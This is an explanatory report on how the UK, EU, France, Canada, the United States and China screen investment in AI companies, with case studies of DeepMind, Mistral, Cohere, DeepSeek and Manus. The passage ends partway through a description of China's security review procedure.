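On March 12, 2026, ministers announced a new definition of the AI sector in the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). It would cover companies that create or modify AI systems, and leave out most of those that only use AI or license someone else's. The 2025 consultation draft also added companies developing systems that create or improve AI capabilities. AI filings should therefore fall, as Paul, Weiss expects in *UK government confirms changes to NSIA mandatory notification sectors*, but a frontier developer would find it much harder to argue that the rules did not apply.

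The change needs secondary legislation, which ministers had promised for 2026. The legislation was still pending on September 28, according to *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI. Until the new rules take effect, buyers must apply the three purposes.

### What the EU regulation changes

The EU's revised investment screening regulation entered into force on July 16, 2026 and applies from January 17, 2028, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026). It replaces a 2019 regulation that mainly helped member states share information about deals. The new regulation requires every member state to screen investment in a common list of sectors, including AI. The duty to have a screening law changes little by itself, because Cyprus, the last of the 27 members without one, was due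 to start screening in April 2026.

Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation*, which described the political agreement before the final text came out, says the list takes its AI definitions from the EU's AI Act and focuses on general-purpose AI relevant to space or defence. General-purpose models can do a wide range of tasks, so the category fits Mistral's products far better than Britain's three purposes do. Lawyers will probably argue about "relevance", since almost any capable language model could be useful to an army.

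The regulation also covers foreign investors who buy through a subsidiary in the EU, but national governments still decide each case (Agence Europe, *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments*, 2026). If an American company bid for Mistral, the European Commission and other member states could comment, but only the French government could block the deal. Barth, Kemp and Coleman (2026), of the law firm Linklaters, note that several countries have already begun to adapt their laws.

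### British statistics on AI deals

Britain's annual figures are the most useful here because they count AI as a separate sector, which CFIUS does not. In the latest reporting year, which ended in March 2026, the government received 1,324 filings, called in 60 deals and issued nine final orders, which impose conditions on a deal or block it. AI accounted for 7% of the call-ins, down from 21% a year earlier, according to Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom government publishes the fifth annual report* (2026).

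| Year to March | All call-ins | AI's share | AI call-ins (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 41 | 15% | About 6 |
| 2025 | 56 | 21% | About 12 |
| 2026 | 60 | 7% | About 4 |

None of the UK's nine final orders in the latest year concerned the AI sector. At least one did the year before, because the Cabinet Office's *National Security and Investment Act 2021 Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) records orders in all but two of the 17 sectors, and neither exception is AI. With numbers this small, the drop could easily be chance. About ten of the deals that the government called in and then released without conditions in the earlier year also involved AI. One deal can belong to several sectors, so officials may have examined some of these companies for reasons unrelated to their AI.

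British ministers rarely intervene in any sector. Macfarlanes' *More screenings, but fewer interventions* (2026) finds that the nine orders, plus four deals that the parties abandoned after a call-in, account for about 1% of all the deals reviewed. The rate was 3.4% three years earlier.

### Why allies worry about American buyers

The American government designed its screening system mainly to keep technology and data away from rivals, and foreign investors hold small stakes in American frontier developers. An ally's leading developer may be small enough for one American company to buy outright.

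British law requires filings from investors of every nationality, including British ones, and Americans get no exemption for coming from an allied country, as White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026) explains. Ministers rejected a parliamentary committee's proposal for a fast track for "allied" capital. The United States includes Britain on its list of excepted states, but Britain gives American investors no equivalent status. American investors took part in 28% of the filings that Britain accepted in the latest year. Investors from France and Luxembourg, the next largest foreign groups, each took part in 6%, and Chinese investors in 2%.

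In practice, Britain still treats American buyers much more gently than Chinese ones. American investors were involved in 23% of the deals called in for review, slightly less than their share of filings. Chinese investors were involved in 30%, fifteen times their share of filings. But two of the nine final orders were associated with the United States (Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues, 2026, *It's that time of the year again*), so allied investors sometimes have to accept conditions.

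RUSI identifies three kinds of harm that British ministers try to prevent: disruption of critical infrastructure or dependence on a foreign supplier for it, damage to defence and intelligence capabilities, and transfers that help an adversary. An American buyer could cause either of the first two without any secrets reaching China. In 2025, for example, ministers let Quantum Design, a Californian company, buy Oxford Instruments' NanoScience business on condition that it kept making and supplying the equipment from Britain. RUSI says political concern about dependence on American technology has grown since President Trump's re-election.

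Canada responded to the same concern in March 2025, during a trade dispute with Washington, by adding economic security to the factors it considers when reviewing foreign investments. In such cases, protecting an industry can be hard to distinguish from protecting national security. A government that loses its only AI developer may lose jobs and tax revenue, but it may also lose its only assured source of a technology that its armed forces use.

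### Would today's law have caught the sale of DeepMind?

Google bought DeepMind, a London company with several dozen staff and hardly any revenue, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. At the time, British ministers could generally intervene in a merger on national security grounds only if the target had UK turnover above £70 million or the two companies together supplied at least a quarter of some market. The deal met neither condition, so the government had no realistic way to review it.

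Under the current law, the analysis would go as follows:

1. *The stake.* Google bought the whole company, far above the 25% threshold.
2. *The activity.* DeepMind researched AI in Britain, so it meets the first half of the definition.
3. *The purpose.* This is doubtful. DeepMind's best-known work in early 2014 was a program that learned to play Atari video games from the images on the screen. It had to recognise objects in those images, but only in order to win the game, and games are not one of the three purposes.
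4. *The call-in power.* Ministers could review the purchase even if Google did not have to file, and could do so for up to five years after it closed.

Google's lawyers would probably have advised it to file anyway. A purchase that needs approval is legally void without it, and the maximum penalty is £10 million or 5% of turnover, whichever is higher. DeepMind also described its methods as general, so they might later have been used in robotics. The proposed new definition would clearly cover DeepMind, because it was creating AI systems.

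The current test fits today's DeepMind, which uses AI to find security flaws in software, better than it fits the start-up that Google bought. Any definition based on uses has this weakness, because general-purpose research may have no sensitive use until years after a foreign company has bought it.

Even with jurisdiction, ministers would probably not have blocked Google's purchase of DeepMind. Google was from a close ally, and DeepMind already had foreign investors, including the American fund Founders Fund and Hong Kong's Horizons Ventures. Ministers would more likely have imposed conditions like those in the Oxford Instruments case, such as keeping DeepMind's research in London, which Google has done without an order.

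Conditions on Google's control of DeepMind might have mattered more. When Google bought the company in 2014, DeepMind's founders reportedly secured promises of an ethics board and a ban on military use of their technology. They later spent years asking for more independence, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had refused. In February 2025 Google dropped a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. A British final order would have let ministers enforce such terms, but only if they had considered them necessary for national security, and few officials would have thought so in 2014.

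### Mistral

ASML, a Dutch company, did not need French approval to take an 11% stake in Mistral, because France requires EU investors to ask permission only when they acquire control of a sensitive business. ASML's seat on Mistral's strategic committee, which advises on strategy and technology, does not give it control. In the United States, a foreign investor with 11% and a say in decisions about sensitive technology could face a CFIUS review.

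The venture firms that own other parts of Mistral are American, so the stricter rule for non-EU investors applies to them. But each could hold just under 25% of the votes without having to file, provided they did not act together or gain control. When Microsoft invested €15 million in Mistral in 2024 as part of a partnership, Britain's competition authority considered a merger investigation but decided that the deal did not give Microsoft enough influence to count as a merger.

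A bid for all of Mistral would be very different. AI is on the French list of critical technologies, and the company supplies the country's armed forces. France has also blocked American buyers. In 2020 it stopped Teledyne from buying Photonis, which makes components for night-vision equipment, and in 2023 it stopped Flowserve from buying Segault, which makes valves for nuclear submarines.

Abu Dhabi's MGX is Mistral's partner in a new computing campus near Paris. French screening generally applies to purchases of existing businesses, so a campus built from scratch can fall outside it. Mistral could therefore come to depend on MGX for computing without any government review.

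France can protect itself here without investment screening. The campus will be in France, where the government controls the permits and the electricity grid, and the state bank Bpifrance is one of the partners. If MGX tried to use the campus to put pressure on Mistral, the French government could respond. The US government would have a much harder time protecting an American developer that depended on computers in Abu Dhabi. The arrangement seems less risky than its absence from the screening system suggests, although the partners have not published the terms that would show what happens in a dispute.

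### Cohere

Canada has gone beyond screening and bought shares in an AI company. On October 29, 2026, it committed up to C$1.6 billion to Cohere, a Toronto developer that sells language models to businesses and governments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) describes this as a commercial investment alongside private investors, including America's Nvidia, the Canadian telephone company Bell and Germany's Schwarz Group. Cohere says the round could reach $7 billion. If both figures are in Canadian dollars, the government would provide at most 23% of that amount.

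*Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise* (Potter, 2026) reports that the government's money came with a promise that Cohere would stay Canadian. Such a promise can cover things that screening cannot. The Investment Canada Act lets the government block a foreign takeover, but it does not let ministers stop a Canadian-owned company from moving its headquarters or researchers to California. The promise is most useful if Ottawa has the right to enforce it, for instance with a veto like the one the American government holds through its golden share in US Steel.

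*Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) presents the government's purchase of a stake in Cohere as a step towards digital sovereignty, while *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (Riehl, 2026) covers the argument it caused in Canada. The government's two roles could now conflict. If an American company offered a high price for Cohere, Ottawa would profit as a shareholder from a sale that it might want to block as a regulator.

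Cohere is also a foreign buyer. In September it signed a merger agreement with the German developer Aleph Alpha. The combined company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, according to *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026). The deal still needed regulatory approval when the companies signed it (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*).

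Germany can review the merger because a Canadian company is a non-EU investor. The AI uses that trigger a mandatory filing include carrying out cyberattacks, spreading disinformation by impersonating people and conducting surveillance, so a language model for civil servants might not qualify. Even when the buyer does not have to file, the German government can examine a non-EU purchase of at least 25% of a German company. Cohere (2026) tried to address German concerns in advance by promising investment in both countries and "governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty".

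If the merger goes through, the Canadian and German governments would probably both review a later American bid for the company. That would give each government some protection, but either could insist on terms the other disliked.

### Does strict review starve developers of capital?

Critics of strict review argue that it keeps away the money domestic developers need. A start-up short of cash may not survive a long review. Its first investors also hope to sell to a large company, and if ministers might block the most likely buyer, the shares are worth less from the start and investors will put their money elsewhere.

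The direct delays look bearable. In Britain, the government takes a median of 11 working days to accept a mandatory filing and another 29 to decide on it, about eight weeks in all. An in-depth review that ends without conditions adds roughly nine weeks. Investors who buy 25% or less of a company usually need no approval, so an ordinary funding round can avoid the wait.

The effect on a future sale is harder to measure, but Photonis gives a rough idea. France refused to let Teledyne buy it for a reported €425 million, and a European investment firm later paid about €370 million, or 13% less. Suppose investors in a British developer hope to sell it to an American company for £1 billion. If they see a 30% chance that ministers will block the sale, and expect the next buyer to pay 13% less, the law reduces their expected proceeds by 30% of £130 million, which is £39 million, or about 4%. That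 should not deter investors who hope to multiply their money many times over. The law would deter them much more if there were no second buyer, which is a real possibility for a frontier developer because few companies outside the United States could afford one.

Screening also cannot explain most of the funding gap with American AI companies. The United States has a strict screening law too, and Mistral and Cohere have both raised money freely from American investors. Yet Anthropic's May 2026 round alone was more than nine times the most that Cohere hopes to raise in its current round.

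DeepMind is the best example for supporters of review, who reply that foreign capital without screening ends in foreign ownership, but it supports them only in part. DeepMind's founders wanted money and computing power on a scale that no British investor was offering, and Google supplied it. In 2019 alone, Google's parent group wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. By comparison, Britain's Sovereign AI Unit started with up to £500 million to support all domestic AI companies. If ministers had blocked the sale to Google in 2014 and offered no alternative, DeepMind might have stayed British but never built its most important systems.

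Review therefore seems most useful to a government that can also find another source of money, as Canada did for Cohere. Even then, it does not stop a foreign company from hiring a developer's staff. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the American developer Inflection, including the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and paid for a licence to its models without buying the company. In a similar deal, British ministers could review the licence, because they can call in purchases of assets such as intellectual property, but they could not use the screening law to stop the researchers from changing jobs.

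## What may Americans invest in Chinese AI?

Americans may buy shares in Chinese AI companies on a stock exchange, and for now they may also buy private stakes in most of them. Since January 2025, US rules have banned private investment in Chinese companies that build AI for armies or spies or that train very large models. Investors must report deals with many other developers. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed to ban nearly all private investment in Chinese AI developers, whatever their models do. American venture money had already been leaving China for years, so a ban would probably hurt Chinese developers less by cutting off money than by cutting off the advice, contacts and reputation that American investors bring.

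### What investors bring besides money

Outbound investment rules rest on the idea that a good investor gives a company more than money. The US Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), the text of the current rules, calls these other contributions "intangible benefits". They include help with management, introductions to talented staff and other investors, access to markets, and the prestige of a famous backer.

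Suppose a leading Californian venture firm invests $20 million in a Beijing start-up. One of the firm's partners finds the start-up a head of engineering and introduces it to customers, and other funds then offer money because they trust the firm's judgement. US export controls can block chip sales to the start-up, but they mostly do not cover this kind of help. In *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026), Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says that capital can speed up the development of military capabilities as surely as technology transfer can.

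The argument also depends on a link between private start-ups and the Chinese state. The US Treasury Department says this link is Beijing's power to direct companies to obtain technologies and to make them share the results with the army and the security services. On this view, an American investor who helps a civilian developer may also be helping the military.

Congress considered controls on outbound investment in 2018, when it expanded CFIUS's powers over inbound deals. Congress weakened or dropped the outbound controls after businesses objected, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026).

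### The 2023 order and the 2025 rules

On August 9, 2023, President Biden declared a national emergency over the threat from sensitive technologies in "countries of concern". His executive order listed only China, including Hong Kong and Macau. It covered semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and required the Treasury to write detailed rules, which took effect on January 2, 2025.

The rules divide the investments they cover into prohibited transactions and notifiable transactions, which the investor must report. Investors have to determine for themselves which rule applies, after what the regulations call a "reasonable and diligent inquiry". The US government doesn't review these deals individually, the way CFIUS reviews inbound investments. Investors who avoid asking questions can be held liable as if they had known the answers. They must file reports within 30 days after a deal closes,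 so the Chinese company usually has the money before the Treasury reads the report.

The rules apply to American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, to American companies, and to anyone who is in the United States. They cover these dealings with a Chinese company in the three sectors:

- buying shares, or notes that can turn into shares
- lending on terms that resemble ownership, such as a share of profits or a board seat
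- building or buying a site in China for the restricted work, such as a new AI laboratory
- entering a joint venture with a Chinese partner to do that work anywhere in the world
- joining a foreign fund that the investor knows will probably invest in Chinese companies in these sectors

An American executive of a foreign fund also may not approve a banned deal, but can avoid liability by staying out of the negotiations and the decision. American companies must take reasonable steps to stop the foreign firms they control from making such deals.

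A company counts as Chinese if it has its headquarters, legal seat or main place of business in China. It also counts if Chinese citizens, companies or public bodies together own at least half of it. A start-up that moves its legal seat to the Cayman Islands therefore still counts as Chinese if its founders are Chinese citizens who kept most of the shares.

Violators face civil penalties under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. In 2025 the maximum penalty was about $378,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever was greater. Wilful violations can be crimes, and the Treasury can force an investor to sell.

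### What the rules leave open

The largest exception is for shares that trade on an exchange, in any country and any currency. Investors may also buy American mutual funds and index funds that hold Chinese shares. Limited partners in a private fund are exempt if they invest $2 million or less, or if their contract bars the fund from using their money for restricted deals. These exceptions do not apply if the investor gets a board seat or other rights beyond the usual protections of a minority shareholder.

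Other exceptions let an American engineer at a Chinese developer accept shares as pay, and let a fund honour a binding promise of capital that it made before 2025. American law can also allow the purchase of a whole Chinese AI business when it would ban the purchase of 2%, because an American buyer may purchase everything that Chinese owners hold in a company if the company then falls outside the rules.

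The exception for listed shares can let Americans invest in a company that the US government has blacklisted. The Beijing developer Zhipu has been on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, since January 2025, and has traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026. An American fund would break the outbound rules if it negotiated privately to buy new Zhipu shares, but it can buy shares from other investors on the exchange, unless separate sanctions forbid it.

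This makes sense if expertise is the main concern. Someone who buys existing shares through a broker gives the company no money and no advice. But demand from American funds can push up the share price, which lets the company raise more money when it next sells shares. The Congressional Research Service asks whether the exceptions for passive investors could help China develop technology with military uses. They probably could help slightly when the investment is in a large listed developer.

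### Banned uses and computing thresholds

The current rules judge an AI company by what its systems are for and how much computing it used to train them. The proposal would drop both tests:

| What the Chinese company develops | Rules since January 2025 | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| AI meant for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Banned | Banned |
| A model trained with more than 10^25 operations | Banned | Banned |
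| A model trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^24 operations | Banned | Banned |
| AI designed partly for military, intelligence or surveillance use | Must report | Banned |
| AI meant for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots | Must report | Banned |
| Any other model trained with more than 10^23 operations | Must report | Banned |
| Smaller AI systems with none of these uses | No restriction | Banned |

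An operation here is one calculation, such as a multiplication, and 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Deals that investors would otherwise only have to report are banned if the company is on certain US blacklists. Zhipu is on such a list, so buying its shares privately would be illegal.

The first and fourth rows are hard to tell apart in practice. Under the current rules, the ban applies if the developer designed a system exclusively for a military purpose or intends it for one. If the developer designed it with the military as only one possible user, the investor must report the investment. The US Treasury Department suggests looking at the developer's funding, customers, training data and test results. A young start-up may have few of these, and its founders may not yet know who will buy the product.

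The computing thresholds were meant to help because investors can apply them without judging anyone's intentions. Officials considered reporting thresholds of 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations and chose the lowest after checking how many publicly known Chinese models it would cover. One commenter wanted the restrictions to start at 10^26. Officials acknowledged in the rules that the thresholds would probably have to change as the technology did.

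### DeepSeek-V3

The Hangzhou developer DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, a week before the rules took effect. Its technical report gives enough detail to check the model against the thresholds. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) that are active for each token, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. The 6 comes from counting the work for one parameter and one token. Producing a prediction takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to correct the parameter takes about four more.

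V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is 33 times the reporting threshold and about a third of the threshold for the general ban. The formula is an approximation, but it would have to be off by a factor of three to change the result. DeepSeek's reported 2.8 million hours of chip time support the estimate, because together they imply that each chip ran at about a third of its top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is normal for training.

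The rules count operations actually performed, so the estimate for V3 should include only the parameters it uses for each token, a small part of its 671 billion total. An investor who mistakenly put the total into the formula would get 6 × 10^25 operations, six times the ban level.

If an American fund bought $100 million of new shares directly from DeepSeek, the purchase would be legal under the current rules, judging by V3 alone, and the fund would have 30 days after closing to report it. This assumes that DeepSeek is on none of the blacklists, does not intend its models for military or intelligence use, and has not since trained a model using more than 10^25 operations. The last assumption could easily be wrong, although a successor with twice V3's active parameters and 50% more training tokens would take 9.9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold.

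V3 also shows the weakness of the thresholds, which were meant to identify China's most worrying developers by the size of their training runs. In January 2025, DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's best public one and briefly cut Nvidia's market value by hundreds of billions of dollars. The extra training needed relatively little computing, so within weeks of taking effect, the rule had missed the developer that alarmed Washington most.

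### The COINS Act

Until December 2025, the programme depended on an emergency declaration that the president had to renew every year. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, put the programme into law for seven years. Skadden's *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) says the act largely keeps the existing bans and reporting duties. The act has no effect on investors until the Treasury issues new regulations, which are due by March 13, 2027.

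The act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the countries of concern, and supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the covered technologies. It covers companies under Chinese "direction or control" even if Chinese owners hold less than half the shares. The Treasury may publish a database of companies that fall under the rules, and must set up a process for advising on particular deals.

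Congress left the technical definitions to the Treasury, which used that freedom for AI. The law firm Freshfields (2026) had reasonably expected in April, based on the statute, that the new restrictions would change little in practice, because sanctions already kept most American money out of the added countries and the existing rules already covered much of supercomputing.

### The October 2026 proposal

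On October 22, 2026, the Treasury proposed to ban investment in any Chinese company that develops a "super intelligence system". The term is a new name for AI and does not set a higher bar than the old one. President Trump had ordered officials to adopt it on September 29, according to Stan's *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (2026). In *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), Rhodium Group interprets the definition as covering anything that runs on an AI model, including agent software, robots, self-driving cars and drones.

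The fund in the example could not buy $100 million of DeepSeek shares, and nobody would need to count operations to decide that. Americans could still buy DeepSeek shares on an exchange if the company ever listed, because the proposal exempts stock market purchases. It also exempts investments of up to $50,000, according to Wiseman and Tang.

The proposal would have a greater effect on companies that the current rules don't cover. For example, a Chinese start-up with a small model that marks school essays can accept American investment today, but apparently could not under the proposal.

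The Treasury had considered this approach before and rejected it. In 2024 it wrote that covering the entire AI sector would have a significantly greater economic impact, and that it wanted to avoid including purely commercial systems with no consequences for national security. Rhodium Group says the Treasury changed course because AI was developing so quickly that officials no longer believed a single benchmark could identify the advanced models. The DeepSeek case supports that view, but it does not show that an essay-marking program is dangerous. The Treasury could instead have lowered the threshold for the ban or kept a reporting category for harmless uses.

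Notifications under the 2024 rule were meant to show the government where American money was going and help it decide what to restrict next. A full ban on AI deals would also take away this information, because only people who had broken the ban would have anything to report.

The proposal widens the programme in several other ways:

- *Biotechnology.* It bans investment in Chinese companies that work on drugs, biofuels or brain-computer interfaces, among other things, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). Congress had allowed the Treasury to add sectors but had not named this one.
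- *Hardware for AI.* High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, and optical components for data centres join the list of banned technologies.
- *Blacklists.* A reportable deal becomes illegal if the company, or one of its affiliates or subsidiaries, is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list.
- *Location.* A company's principal place of business would include the place where it does most of its work, so an office in Singapore would protect it less.
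- *Americans abroad.* An American executive of a foreign company would have to report any notifiable deal that he or she knowingly directs.

Lawyers disagree about how much the proposed rule would change. *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes the changes to the scope as modest because the framework of bans, reports and exceptions stays the same. WilmerHale, another law firm, calls the expansion significant. For AI, at least, WilmerHale's description is more accurate.

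Comments are due on December 7, 2026, and the Treasury may still narrow the ban. The new rules would not be retroactive, and the current rules remain in force until the Treasury finalizes the new ones.

### How much American money is there?

American investors took part in 17% of funding deals for Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021, according to a count published in 2023 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The count found 167 American investors in 401 deals. Those deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37% of all the money Chinese AI companies raised in that period.

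The 37% includes all the money raised in any round that at least one American joined, even the money from Chinese and other investors, because databases rarely show how much each investor put in. The actual American share was lower, perhaps much lower. In 2024 a House of Representatives committee investigated five American venture firms that had been active in China and found that they had invested about $1.9 billion in Chinese AI companies. That is less than 5% of the $40.2 billion, though other Americans also invested.

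American venture investment in China, across all industries, fell from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to the data company PitchBook, before any rule restricted it. Beijing's crackdown on its own technology companies, slower growth and fear of future American controls all contributed, so the fall cannot be attributed to the executive order of August 2023.

The newest evidence comes from the US Treasury Department's proposed *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), which reports about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, from venture firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals. That is about 57 a year for AI and semiconductors together. The Treasury doesn't give a separate figure for AI.

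Before the programme started, the Treasury estimated how many deals it would affect. PitchBook listed 318 American investments in Chinese semiconductor, AI and quantum companies from about 2021 to 2023, an average of 106 a year. Officials thought the database missed many deals, so they tripled the average and planned for 318 a year. Actual reports have numbered about half the lower figure and less than a fifth of the higher one.

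The rules may not have halved American investment. Some of the earlier deals would now be illegal and so would not be reported, and others would fall under an exception. The decline that began in 2022 may simply have continued, and some investors may also have failed to report. The Treasury says it has been watching deals that might have been banned or that nobody reported, but it does not say how many it found. Still, 57 deals a year is a small number, and a ban on the AI deals among them would stop even fewer.

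### Benchmark and Manus

The most public test of the rules was a fairly small deal. In April 2025 Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture firm, led a $75 million funding round for the company behind Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and data analysis with little supervision. Its Chinese founders had launched Manus the month before, when most of their staff were in China. The round reportedly valued the company at about $500 million, which would give the new investors a combined stake of about 15%.

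Semafor reported in May 2025 that the Treasury was asking Benchmark about its investment in Manus. Benchmark's lawyers had reportedly approved the investment because Manus built on other companies' models and did not develop its own. Manus later moved its headquarters to Singapore. Rhodium Group says the Treasury struggled to justify its review because of that move.

Manus's address was probably the lesser problem, because the current rules also treat a company as Chinese if Chinese citizens and firms own at least half of it, and Manus's founders and early backers were largely Chinese. It was harder to tell whether Manus had "developed" an AI system. Under the current rules, a company whose software runs on someone else's model counts as developing an AI system only if it designs or substantively modifies that model. Manus said that it used Anthropic's Claude and versions of Alibaba's Qwen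 models that it had trained further. Running Claude would not count as development, but modifying Qwen for a commercial product might.

Even that would not have settled whether Benchmark had to report the investment, since Manus was a general assistant with none of the listed uses. It would have crossed the threshold of 10^23 operations only if the operations Alibaba used to train Qwen counted as part of Manus's system. If they did, Benchmark had to file a report but did not have to give up the investment. The Treasury has announced no penalty.

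The proposal would remove nearly all of this uncertainty and would have barred Benchmark's investment. It would count agent software as an AI system, give more weight to a company's main place of work than to its official headquarters, and cover companies under Chinese direction even without majority Chinese ownership.

In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus for a reported $2 billion or more, at least four times its valuation in Benchmark's round. The exception described above allows an American company to buy out all the Chinese owners, and Meta said that none would remain. China later issued its own ruling on the sale.

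### Can Chinese state money replace it?

The usual objection to outbound rules is that China does not need American money, because state funds can replace it. In January 2025 China set up a national AI fund with 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion, and two months later it announced plans for a state-backed technology fund to raise 1 trillion yuan over 20 years. The Treasury conceded in 2024 that investors from other countries, including non-allies, might also replace Americans, and said it could not estimate how many would. One such investor is Prosperity7, the Saudi fund that invested in Zhipu that year.

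DeepSeek's history supports the objection. The company built V3 with profits from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund with the same founder, and without American venture capital. Its hardest problem was getting advanced chips, which outbound investment rules do not restrict.

The reply is that a government can supply capital but not the skills of a good venture firm, and there is decent evidence that those skills matter. *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (2016), by Shai Bernstein, Xavier Giroud and Richard Townsend, studied new airline routes that shortened the trip between American venture firms and companies they had already backed. The companies then produced about 3% more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. Since the investors were already in place, the improvement presumably came from their closer involvement. The effect is small, and the study looked at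 a little more contact with an investor, not at losing one altogether.

Evidence from China is less favourable to the reply. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), by Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, compares Chinese state funds with private ones. The state funds picked companies that looked weaker when they invested. But those companies then grew faster than the ones private funds chose, and private investors often invested in them after the state did. Companies with more room to improve may grow faster under any owner, so this does not prove that officials are better investors, but it makes it hard to argue that state money is simply wasted.

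China also has venture expertise at home. Sequoia, one of Silicon Valley's most successful venture firms, ran a Chinese business for almost two decades before announcing in 2023 that it would separate. The Chinese partners kept their staff, contacts and portfolio under the name HongShan. Chinese investors had learned much of what American investors could teach them long before the first outbound investment rule.

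American backing is harder to replace for a start-up that wants customers in the West. A firm like Benchmark can reassure those customers and make introductions, while a state fund might even put them off. So a ban would probably hurt companies like Manus more than companies like DeepSeek, although DeepSeek's models seem much more useful to the Chinese state.

Manus also complicates the theory behind the rules. The company moved to Singapore within months of taking American money, and by the end of the year it had agreed to sell itself to an American company. Benchmark's contacts and standing may have helped draw it away from China. It is unclear how often that would happen, and most Chinese founders who take foreign money stay where they are. But the proposal would treat both outcomes the same, and its only general exemption would be for deals that the Treasury finds to be in the national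 interest.

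## How does China control foreign ownership of its AI companies?

China can block a foreign investor from taking control of a sensitive company, and it restricts the export of some technology and data. It also limits foreign ownership of internet businesses, and in 2026 officials reportedly told several AI developers to get approval before accepting American investment. That April, China used these powers to order Meta to give up Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore. Foreigners can still buy shares in listed Chinese developers.

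### Manus's move and sale

Xiao Hong, who had built software tools in Wuhan, founded the company behind the AI agent Manus in Beijing in April 2022. According to Chambers and Partners' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, its engineers developed an early version of the agent, and Xiao still owned 28% of the company in early 2025. In 2023 the founders built an offshore structure that included a Singapore company to run the overseas business and a Hong Kong company that owned a second Beijing company, where development continued (Zhou and Dong, 2026, *China rejects foreign acquisition of an AI agent project*).

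Manus launched in March 2025 and raised money from Benchmark soon afterwards. That summer it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. It dismissed dozens of other employees and reportedly blocked Chinese users from its website. By December it had 105 employees, all in Singapore, Tokyo or San Francisco. But its Chinese companies still existed, and Meta promised to wind down the remaining business in China, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026).

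Meta announced its purchase of Manus on December 29, 2025. The parties never disclosed the price, which press reports put at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. According to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), the deal closed that month and Meta began integrating Manus into its business.

On January 8, 2026, China's Commerce Ministry said it would check whether Meta's deal with Manus complied with rules on export controls, technology trade and outbound investment. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal* suggested at the time that Beijing might not act against Manus, because the company seemed to have left China completely.

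In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, summoned Xiao and his chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them not to leave the country. The Wall Street Journal described the instruction as guidance, not a formal ban, and the Commerce Ministry said it knew nothing about it.

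On April 27, the NDRC's security review office prohibited the foreign acquisition of the "Manus project" and ordered the parties to undo it. The one-sentence notice gave no reasons and did not name Meta.

By June, Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). In August, Manus announced that it was independent again and told some users that it would delete the data they had generated since the sale. In October it raised more than $500 million from Chinese investors, including Boyu Capital, IDG Capital, Tencent and HongShan, the former Chinese arm of Sequoia. China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China's Rejection of Meta's Acquisition* (2026) says Manus had reportedly sought a valuation of $4 billion, about twice what Meta paid, and plans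 to hire in China again as well as abroad.

### The security review

The legal basis was a set of rules from 2021, translated in Baker McKenzie's *Measures for Security Review of Foreign Investments* (2020). The rules cover "direct or indirect" foreign investment in China. Investors must file before buying any stake in a defence-related business. In other important sectors, including information technology and "key technologies", they must file only if they get "actual control". An investor has actual control if it owns at least half the company or can strongly influence the board, shareholder votes, or decisions about business, staff, finances or technology.

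1. *Initial check.* The office has 15 working days to decide whether to review the deal.
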